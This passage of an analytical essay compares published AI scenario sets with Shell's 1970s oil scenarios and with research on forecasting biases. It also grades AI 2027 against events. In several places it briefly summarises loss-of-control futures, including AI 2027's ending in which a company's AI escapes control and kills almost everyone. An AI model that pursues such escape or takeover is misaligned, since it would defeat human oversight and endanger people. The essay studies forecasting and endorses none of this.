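The office kept the five original uncertainties, the method and many of the themes, with small changes, but rewrote all the scenarios and all the evidence behind them. It merged a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly helps workers, to balance the risks with more opportunities.

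The bottom of the capability scale also had to move. In 2023 it described systems that only responded to requests. By 2026 AI agents were completing software tasks that take people hours, which ruled out that extreme with four years still to go. A score of 1 now means that AI writes nearly all code and completes some tasks that would take an experienced person days, so scores from the two editions cannot be compared. A department that had used the 2023 list of uncertainties to question its plans could keep using it, but one that had relied on the details of the stories would have had to start again.

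The office's manual says that scenarios should look at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20. The 2026 set looks less than five years ahead, and its details may become outdated even within that time.

The path on which progress "continues" is also slower than the trend in METR's time horizons. On that path, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. In November 2026 the longest horizon was 27 hours. A working month is about 160 hours, or 2.6 more doublings. The horizon would reach that length in May 2028 at the old doubling time of seven months, and in August 2027 at the latest one of 3.6 months. The comparison is imperfect because METR's horizons are based on a 50% success rate on mostly software tasks, while the scenarios describe reliable work across most remote jobs. Even so, treating the two middle scenarios as the trend line extended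 to 2030 would be a mistake.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy best show what the method adds to a trend line. They have the same capability score and almost the same description of what AI can do, but their economic outcomes differ. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, a finance ministry would not know which one to prepare for. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing keep people involved in most tasks, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Spending falls, much of the profit goes abroad and British growth suffers.

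### Breaks that the 2026 set contains and leaves out

All three kinds of qualitative break appear in the 2026 set. The rate of progress changes in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where it slows after 2028. The mechanism changes in Take-Off, where automated research leads to rapid self-improvement. Institutions change in several scenarios, including Take-Off, where the leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government and China nationalises its AI industry.

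Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, so none combines very capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that better AI would be used more, but notes that restricted access or legal and cultural barriers could prevent this. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but this combination disappeared in the merger.

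The revision also removed the future in which extremely capable AI stays fairly safe. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge had a safety score of 4, and its successor, Take-Off, has a security score of 1. The change makes the scenario clearer, but it may lead readers to think that rapid progress and loss of control always occur together. The set also no longer has a scenario for planners who want to know which precautions would keep a take-off safe.

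None of the scenarios includes a halt to AI development either. The lowest capability score still means substantial progress, and the highest cooperation score means shared safety standards that some countries don't follow. The rule against new UK policy doesn't explain this gap, because other governments could stop training runs without British help.

### The Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents its scenarios on two axes. The first is whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off into narrower systems. The second is whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. Plateau ends either with cheap, useful AI that people have time to adapt to, or with criminals using freely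 available models for a wave of cyberattacks.

Two axes give only four quadrants, so they alone cannot have produced five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors and kept nine as yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. It removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which twenty experts helped revise. The centre excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry, whereas the UK office took advice from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, among others.

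Progress slows in two of the British scenarios, but never because of an AI incident. In the centre's Diplomacy scenario, a major incident sharply slows the growth of training runs, and one of the endings is called Unstable Pause. In one ending of Arms Race, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips. Neither event is on the two axes, so a group that built four scenarios from the axes alone could easily have missed both.

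As worded, the first axis ties rapid progress to automated research, so it has no clear place for rapid progress that comes from a new training method, as with reasoning models in 2024.

Some of the rules for removing combinations are also questionable. One removes any arms race between the US and China in which nobody has automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without it. But governments could start a race years before automation arrives because they expect it. Another rule removes combinations in which, without an international agreement, one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals while the American lead over China is less than a year. This is impossible if the leading developer is American, but the leader could be Chinese, so the rule also removes futures in which China is well ahead.

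The centre dropped a third group of futures, in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lead to no large-scale misuse. It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, but it did not call these futures unlikely. Leaving them out is sensible for a warning, but the resulting set would mislead a reader who used it to judge whether such models do more good than harm.

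The two organisations treat job losses differently. The centre dropped them as a separate factor because job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The British office made them a separate uncertainty, and its two middle scenarios show equally capable AI with very different effects on employment. The British approach is better for a labour ministry because it allows employment to break from its trend even when AI capability stays on its own.

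For each scenario, the centre also drew a curve of the computing used in the largest training run. It assumed that this computing would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Takeoff, with growth slowing over time, and used estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper limit. When a scenario included a war or a major incident, the centre adjusted the curve to fit. The numbers make the scenarios easier to compare, but they are not evidence that the breaks will happen.

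### Plausible futures without probabilities

Both organisations call their scenarios plausible and decline to say how probable they are. In the 2023 set, "plausible" meant that the experts consulted by the Government Office for Science generally felt the scenarios could happen. A scenario either passes or fails this test, so one with a 3% chance of happening and one with a 40% chance can both pass.

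Kahn valued plausibility because decision-makers ignore stories they find absurd. But he advised against keeping to the most plausible or probable events, since events often unfold in ways that observers would have rejected beforehand. This is a serious problem for using any expert test of plausibility to look for qualitative breaks, because experts judge what could happen partly by what has happened, and a break by definition departs from the past.

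The case for withholding probabilities rests on deep uncertainty, the Government Office for Science's term for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The Office argues that calculation cannot remove such uncertainty. A probability of 15% for Take-Off would be a guess that looked like a measurement. Readers might then ignore any scenario with a low number, or plan only for the one with the highest. The centre wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, without ranking them. Past AI forecasts give this argument some support, since even well-informed people gave low odds to things that soon happened.

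Probabilities for the office's scenarios would also be hard to interpret because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The real future may mix them or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to one. The three paths for capability don't have this problem, because progress will slow, continue or accelerate. Forecasters could give each path a probability once someone had defined the boundaries.

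The objection is that a planner with a limited budget has to set priorities. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in Take-Off, but is useless in the other four scenarios. On average, it is worth buying only if the probability of Take-Off is above 10%, and the planner can't decide without some view of whether it is. Treating the five scenarios as equally likely would give each a probability of 20%, a figure nobody has defended.

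One reply is to look for policies that help in every scenario. A few came out of the 2023 set, including better AI skills and closer international cooperation. These are worth having, but they tend to be general. Expensive measures often help in only one or two scenarios, and the odds matter most for these measures. A better reply is that planners rarely need an exact probability. In the example, they only need to judge whether Take-Off is more or less likely than 10%, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree about that.

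In practice, scenario builders still judge how likely their scenarios are, but without giving numbers. The office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which makes Open Frontier less likely than the other scenarios. In its exercise on sudden shocks, participants consider which scenarios a shock would make "more or less likely". The Centre for Future Generations describes futures without major disruption as unlikely.

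When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it took high AI capability as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It therefore planned as if the two slow scenarios had almost no chance of happening, or at least didn't matter. That may have been a good decision, but without a stated probability for those scenarios, nobody can check later whether the judgement behind it was sound.

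## Case histories and experiments on scenario planning

The evidence for scenario planning comes from the histories of organisations that used it and from experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement. A scenario with no probability attached cannot be scored the way Epoch AI scored forecasts of test results. Supporters of scenario planning cite the history of the oil company Shell before the 1973 price shock far more than any other.

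### What Shell's planners foresaw

In the late 1960s Shell planned six years ahead with a computer system based on an assumption of steady growth. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) describes a Shell paper of January 1971 in which forecast oil prices did not exceed $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985. Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist three years after that paper.

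Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work through most of the 1970s, wrote the best-known account of what came next. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that one of Shell's experimental studies of the year 2000 had already predicted major breaks in the price of oil. To understand the forces behind the market, the planners considered what each oil-producing country would want instead of only extrapolating demand. If Iran met the projected demand, its reserves would soon shrink, so it would do better to raise its price than its output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend all the revenue, and inflation would erode the value of money in the bank. They concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a pressing need for the income. Demand could therefore keep growing at the old rate only if the producers acted against their own interests, a problem that extrapolating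 demand could not reveal.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top management. Three began with a supply disruption in 1975, when oil companies and producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement. These three differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the resulting shortage.

The other three scenarios assumed there would be enough oil, and the planners wrote them mainly to show how much this required. One, which they called "three miracles", needed large discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war, accident or surge in demand. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region. For three independent regions, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 0.3³, or less than 3%. Managers who considered steady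 growth the cautious assumption were relying on a series of unlikely events.

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo during a war with Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled within months. The table compares this and later events with what Shell's planners had written, according to Wack and Jefferson.

| Date | What the planners wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975 | About $11 |
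| September 1972 | A disruption of supply in 1975, in three of six scenarios | Disruption in October 1973 |
| January 1973 | $6.15 a barrel in the highest scenario | About $11 to $12 in 1974 |
| January 1976 | Nuclear power expected to approach half of electricity by 1990 | Less than a fifth worldwide |
| January 1977 | No major impact from solar power before the first decades of the 21st century | Rapid growth from the 2010s |

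Shell's planners imagined the break well and explained why it would happen, but they dated it about two years too late, and their highest price was roughly half the actual one. Jefferson recalls suggesting $10 to $12 to Shell's chairman before joining the company. That was a better forecast than any of the scenarios, although the evidence is a recollection published half a century later.

### What the managers did

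The 1972 presentation went well, but Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. The planners concluded that a good document was not enough and that they had to change managers' beliefs about how the oil market worked.

Their 1973 scenarios therefore treated the disruption as certain, leaving only its date, size and consequences open. The planners told the exploration division that it was about to lose most of its concessions, and told the refining and marketing divisions that their industry would grow slowly. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. This technique is useful to anyone who expects a break but cannot date it.

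Wack writes that the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions because the shock would affect each country differently. Wack says this helped the company adjust faster. The planners had also warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, but they expected those governments to react only after the event.

The scenarios also contributed to a bad investment. One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear power a much larger share of the world's energy. Jefferson links this work to Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new nuclear reactor design. Shell later decided that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and sold its share in 1981. Accounts of the scenarios' success often omit this purchase, though the head of planning at the time said that the team's work had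 led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power.

Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report in their history *Living in the Futures* (2013) that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, despite the planners' success in 1973, and that the programme came close to closure at least three times.

Historians disagree about how much the early scenarios mattered. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that business journalists and publishers made Wack a legend years later. Two articles by Shell staff from 1979 and 1980 present the scenarios as an ordinary business tool and don't mention Wack. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, accepts much of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. British government archives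 suggest that the scenario method also influenced how Edward Heath's government responded to the crisis.

That influence served Shell's interests. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archive, argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. It describes recurring pairs of futures in which open markets brought prosperity and state control brought decline. Scenarios from AI companies carry a similar risk, since an organisation that chooses which futures to describe can make its preferred policy look like the only sensible one.

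### Why one success is weak evidence

Even if Shell did foresee the shock and benefit from it, that would not show that scenario planning was the reason. By Wack's own account, the main discovery, that sellers would gain control of the oil market, came from earlier long-range studies, and Shell then tried scenario planning as a better way to think about it. The method may have done more to spread the insight than to produce it.

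Like Shell, other oil companies foresaw supply problems. *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a 1967 study in which BP predicted that producers would limit supply, and Turnbull notes that other companies warned governments of shortages. If companies with and without scenarios saw the shock coming, the scenarios explain less of Shell's foresight.

There is also the problem of choosing the case after the result is known. By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term scenarios and updates, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. At two or three a round, that is about 80 stories. If each had only a 3% chance of looking prophetic by luck, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one such success would be

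1 − 0.97^80 ≈ 0.91

The 3% figure is only an illustration, and Shell's planners had good reasons to expect a shock, so luck is not the most likely explanation. But even a method with no predictive value would probably have produced a famous success somewhere by now, especially since thousands of other organisations have written scenarios.

A fair test would list companies before a shock and afterwards compare those that used scenarios with those that didn't. The closest evidence Wilkinson and Kupers cite is a survey of 77 large companies, which found that formal foresight programmes improved a company's ability to notice and respond to change. Such surveys depend heavily on the opinions of people inside the companies, who may have chosen or run the programmes themselves.

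### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, whose scenarios had inspired Shell's, also made forecasts that can be scored. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". A prediction counted as a success if its average rating was at or above the level for "a good prediction" that had come true.

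About 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. The best included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, a much higher share than in other fields.

Whether a 45% success rate is impressive depends on how bold the forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that there is no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. Many of the forecasts were also vague. For example, the experts who assessed the outcomes disagreed about whether a prediction of "new techniques" for keeping fit had come true.

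Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that responsible people could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right about 70 to 80% of the time.

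The Brier score gives a measure of the error. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a probability of 92.5%, their score was

0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.925)² ≈ 0.47

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient reading, in which "great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. The score would then be 0.29, which is still worse than 0.25.

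The list contains forecasts rather than scenarios, and the book denied that it was trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. The list therefore tests the judgement of leading scenario writers more than their method. According to *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), projecting the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine. Electronics was the one large field where it would have underestimated progress. Two people famous for imagining unusual futures seem to have missed an important kind of break, in which progress slows across most fields at once.

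Science fiction also mixes successful and failed predictions, but it has no ready-made list of them to score. William Gibson's stories of the early 1980s described cyberspace, a shared world inside computer networks, a decade before most people had heard of the internet. But the future in his novel *Neuromancer* (1984) has no mobile phones, and the hero walks past a row of ringing payphones. Human hibernation and undersea cities were also common in the genre. Readers have little reason to remember the failed inventions, so counting them would require choosing the books first, for example every novel nominated for a major prize in the 1960s, and then scoring every invention in them as Albright's experts did.

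### How detail distorts probability

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of coming true. For an even chance, each step would need to be about 93% likely. Readers tend not to multiply the probabilities, because each new step also makes the story more coherent.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 at a congress of professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination cannot be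 more likely than the suspension alone, but it seemed over three times as likely because the invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension.

However, an outcome can be likely even if every detailed scenario leading to it is unlikely. Suppose AI could come to do most AI research by any of six mutually exclusive routes, each with a probability of 10%. Each detailed scenario would then have a probability of at most 10%, but the outcome would have a probability of 60%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one scenario can therefore show that this path is unlikely, but that shows little about how likely the outcome is.

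Describing several routes to an outcome creates a different bias, called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen US death had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Naming the causes made students think of possibilities that the general description had left vague.

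Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of political experts, found the same effect in scenario exercises. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts work through detailed possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. As they unpacked each future, they raised its probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more susceptible than the "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea. The foxes could imagine more ways for events to unfold, so they gave too much weight to too many of them. The exercises made forecasts less accurate, since most of the dramatic changes did not happen.

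Making the probabilities add up to 100% does not fully solve this. An official might initially see a 10% chance of some break in AI development by 2030. After reading about five mutually exclusive breaks, the official gives each one 8% and still puts the chance of no break at 75%, for a total of 115%. Dividing every figure by 1.15 brings the total to 100% but leaves the chance of a break at about 35%, even though the official has read only descriptions of possible breaks and no new evidence that one will happen.

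Whether this does harm depends on how good the original estimate was. In 2025 and 2026 most forecasters underestimated AI progress, and Todd gave only a 7% chance to a mathematical result that arrived more than a year before the deadline. An exercise that inflated the probability of dramatic change would have improved many of those forecasts but made a forecast for Quebec worse. Scenarios raise probabilities in both cases, so a planner needs other evidence about how often such breaks occur.

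### Experiments on confidence and choice

Supporters often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. In a common test of overconfidence, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some future value, such as next year's sales. Overconfident people give ranges so narrow that the true value falls outside them much more than 10% of the time. In "Multiple Scenario Development" (1993), Paul Schoemaker, a former member of Shell's planning group, reported experiments in which students gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow, as they usually are.

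Later results conflict with this. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that scenarios could make people more confident in their forecasts. A broad review, *Forecasting* (2020), describes an experiment in which people saw an optimistic scenario followed by a pessimistic one, or the reverse. Seeing the opposing scenario made them more confident in their first predictions, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side. The review concludes that scenarios have "only circumstantial" benefits for forecast accuracy.

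There is better evidence that scenarios affect choices. One such effect is on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In the classic demonstration, most people prefer a medical programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 patients to a gamble with the same average result, but most reject it when told that 400 will certainly die. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. These results are encouraging, but people who are less swayed by wording may still fail to imagine the change that matters.

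Students may also react differently from people who know the subject. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with experts. In workshops on American transport infrastructure, the experts judged whether to invest in particular parts of the network, using scenarios that their companies and agencies meant to apply in their own planning. Each participant had judged the same investments two to six days earlier, before seeing any of the four scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016, *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*).

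Using several scenarios did not change the experts' confidence overall, but it did change their choices. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less favourable if it was not. A day of discussion with colleagues cannot alone explain this change, because its direction depended on the scenario. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* adds that participants tended to move towards more flexible options.

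Flexibility is valuable when a break is possible but its timing is hard to predict. For example, a port authority might buy land for a second terminal without building the terminal. The experiments also show the danger that whoever writes the scenarios can make an investment more popular by describing a future in which it pays off. The workshops cannot show whether the experts' new choices were better, because the infrastructure will be in use for decades.

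A laboratory game avoids that difficulty because its designers know the right answer. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who imagined several scenarios switched more readily because they came to believe in a new strategy, though the benefit depended on how well they had done before. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how people cope with a qualitative break, but it tests only whether they adapt once the old approach is failing, not whether they can foresee the change.

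*Polyscene* (2026), which introduces software for writing scenarios, still calls the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed". Workshops usually build scenarios around a few uncertainties, whereas the software explores as many combinations of events as the available computing power allows. This could turn up breaks that a group of experts would overlook or reject. But if people inflate the probability of every future they read about, giving them hundreds of futures could make their estimates worse.

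### Scenarios as an aid to attention

Many practitioners would say that most of these tests measure the wrong thing, because a scenario succeeds if it makes managers notice something they would otherwise have missed, even if it never comes true. Wilkinson and Kupers argue that scenarios should be plausible, memorable and disposable. Managers can discuss an unwelcome future without supporting or opposing it, and then discard the story. Ted Newland, who started Shell's long-term studies, described the aim as "to manipulate people into being open-minded".

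The defence is reasonable for many uses, just as a fire drill can be useful without predicting a fire. But imagining a future can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win, although Carroll had given them no new information.

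Shell's success also fits this defence badly. The 1972 scenarios gave managers a range of futures, and most managers carried on as before. In 1973 the planners ruled out the comfortable futures and set out to convince managers that a disruption was inevitable. This was a prediction, and Shell was fortunate that it was right. If the shock had come fifteen years later, the same campaign might now be a standard example of planners talking a company out of profitable growth.

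### Where the histories and experiments agree and clash

The case histories and experiments both suggest that scenarios change decisions more reliably than they improve estimates. Shell's planners got the date and the price wrong, but their warning was useful to a company deciding how many refineries and tankers to build. The transport experts changed their investments without becoming more or less confident. The experiments may also explain Shell's nuclear purchase, since an investment becomes more attractive when it does well in a vivid scenario.

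People changed their minds more readily in the experiments than at Shell. Experts in the workshops revised their judgements within days, whereas most decision centres at Shell did not act on the 1972 scenarios, and many managers changed their minds only after the embargo had begun. One likely reason is that a workshop participant can revise an answer without consequences, while a manager who cancels a refinery must defend the decision to colleagues and may lose a budget. Experiments therefore probably overstate how much scenarios will change a large organisation.

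A company with many national branches could test this directly. It could randomly choose half of them for scenario workshops, record every branch's plans and probability estimates before and after the workshops, and compare the results when a shock arrived. Shell in 1972 would have been ideal for this test because its national companies were independent.

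## Published AI scenarios checked against events

Shell's managers received six scenarios without probabilities in 1972, so nobody can say exactly how accurate the set was. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it has one main storyline and dates most events to a month or season. The AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025 and has since graded it twice.

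### One dated story instead of a set

A single dated story covers only one future, unlike a set of scenarios, but it commits its writers to claims that may turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their goal is "predictive accuracy", and they invited critics to publish rival stories so that people could later judge who was right.

A writer who always picks the likeliest next event will produce a story that is too calm. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any one month it probably won't, so the writer leaves it out every time. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is

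1 − 0.97^33 ≈ 0.63

Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, although critics would have objected to each one. This is a problem for scenarios meant to anticipate qualitative breaks, since many breaks are unlikely in any given month.

AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. In the ending they wrote first, a company keeps racing its rivals and loses control of its AI, which kills almost everyone in 2030. They later wrote a second ending from the same starting point, in which the company slows down and people stay in charge.

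Lifland recalls that they also tried to write a good ending in which making the AI safe took much longer than two or three months. They gave up because they couldn't find believable geopolitics for it. From the failed draft they learned how much their good ending depended on a quick technical fix, which they could not have learned from a trend line.

The story and the numbers behind it were only loosely connected. According to Lifland, the computing power estimates went into the story early. The timing forecasts came later and mostly explained dates already in the text, because moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

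### The break at the centre and its odds

In the story, AI takes over AI research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. A progress multiplier measures the resulting speedup. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI's help as they would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. By December 2027, AI is much better than the best people at every mental task.

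The multiplier m applies only to algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing, which AI does not yet speed up. Total progress therefore runs at about

(m + 1) / 2

times the normal speed. That is only 1.25 times in early 2026, but 5.5 times in June 2027. A break of this kind would be hard to see at first, because a 25% increase in speed is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year.

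Kokotajlo and Lifland write that their account of 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on "extrapolating straight lines". The feedback loop becomes important only in 2027, so almost everything that could be graded so far tests the extrapolation more than the break.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) also published odds, in *Timelines Forecast*, on when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The story puts this in March 2027. The table gives the forecasts, including those of three professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch, after each forecaster had allowed for influences outside the models.

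| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians are later than the date in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by the co-author Scott Alexander, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which gives roughly a one in five chance that events move at least as quickly. If superhuman coders arrive in 2029, the story will be wrong but its authors' forecasts will look good. The forecasts have such wide intervals that almost no arrival date would count heavily against them.

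The forecast also assumes that neither governments nor the companies themselves slow AI down. In 2026 both did, at least briefly.

### The essay of 2021

Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of the success of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued in this way to 2026.

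In the entry for 2025, making models bigger no longer matters most, and developers instead make them "run longer" before answering. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, do something close to this. The essay therefore described a change of mechanism three years in advance.

It was less accurate about the training methods developers would use. Kokotajlo expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology, and that he "got lucky" with the exact years.

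*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. It judged 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building", were also easy to satisfy.

The predictions about technology were more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to flood the internet and split it into territories with rival ideologies, each with its own software. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he told Collier that the effect is hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did.

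As with Shell, people chose this case after they knew the result. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on writing such stories. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, he recalled an exercise in which some people wrote dated forecasts like his, while others wrote fiction about a day in somebody's life. Grading every dated forecast from the workshop would show whether the method works or whether one participant was unusually good or lucky.

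### How to calculate a pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the first grading of *AI 2027*, concluded that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. A simple way to calculate such a figure is to divide the time the story allowed for a change by the time it actually took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, so the pace on this measure is 2/6, or 33%.

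Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted.

The overall figure depends on how the grader combines such results. The project sorted its 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The project argues that computing power is a weaker indicator of progress than capabilities are. Its method is reasonable, but it lowers the result by up to 26 percentage points.

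The measured pace of progress against a forecast also depends on the baseline. METR's time horizon for 80% success advanced at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up research fell behind schedule largely because they decided AI had helped less in early 2025 than they originally thought.

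To turn a pace p into a new date, the project stretches the story's calendar. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the story, 32 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, it would take

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months

which gives May 2029. In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which would bring the date forward to somewhere between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the August review dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Part of the rise may therefore come from a different list of measures.

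Stretching the scenario's timeline is another form of trend extrapolation, because it assumes that a ratio measured before the break will still hold during it. If AI-run research turned out to be half as productive as the authors expect, progress could match the scenario until the end of 2026 and then fall far behind.

Later data are less favourable than the August figure. According to the February grading, a run of the old timing model at the story's speed would reach an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November the longest horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours, at the easier standard of 50% success. Even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 27 hours to 120 would take almost eight months. METR's newer tasks may be harder than the old ones, and companies may have better models in-house, but progress on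 this measure is clearly behind the story.

The authors choose which predictions count and grade the results themselves. They have published their spreadsheet, so others can check the work, and they have reported embarrassing misses. The test would be stronger if outsiders chose the predictions and the scoring rules before anyone knew the results.

### What the story got right and wrong

In the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that using AI to speed up AI research would start to produce results, and that models would solve well-defined programming problems very quickly but need careful management. According to the August review, this section was accurate, and few people who followed the spread of coding agents that spring would disagree.

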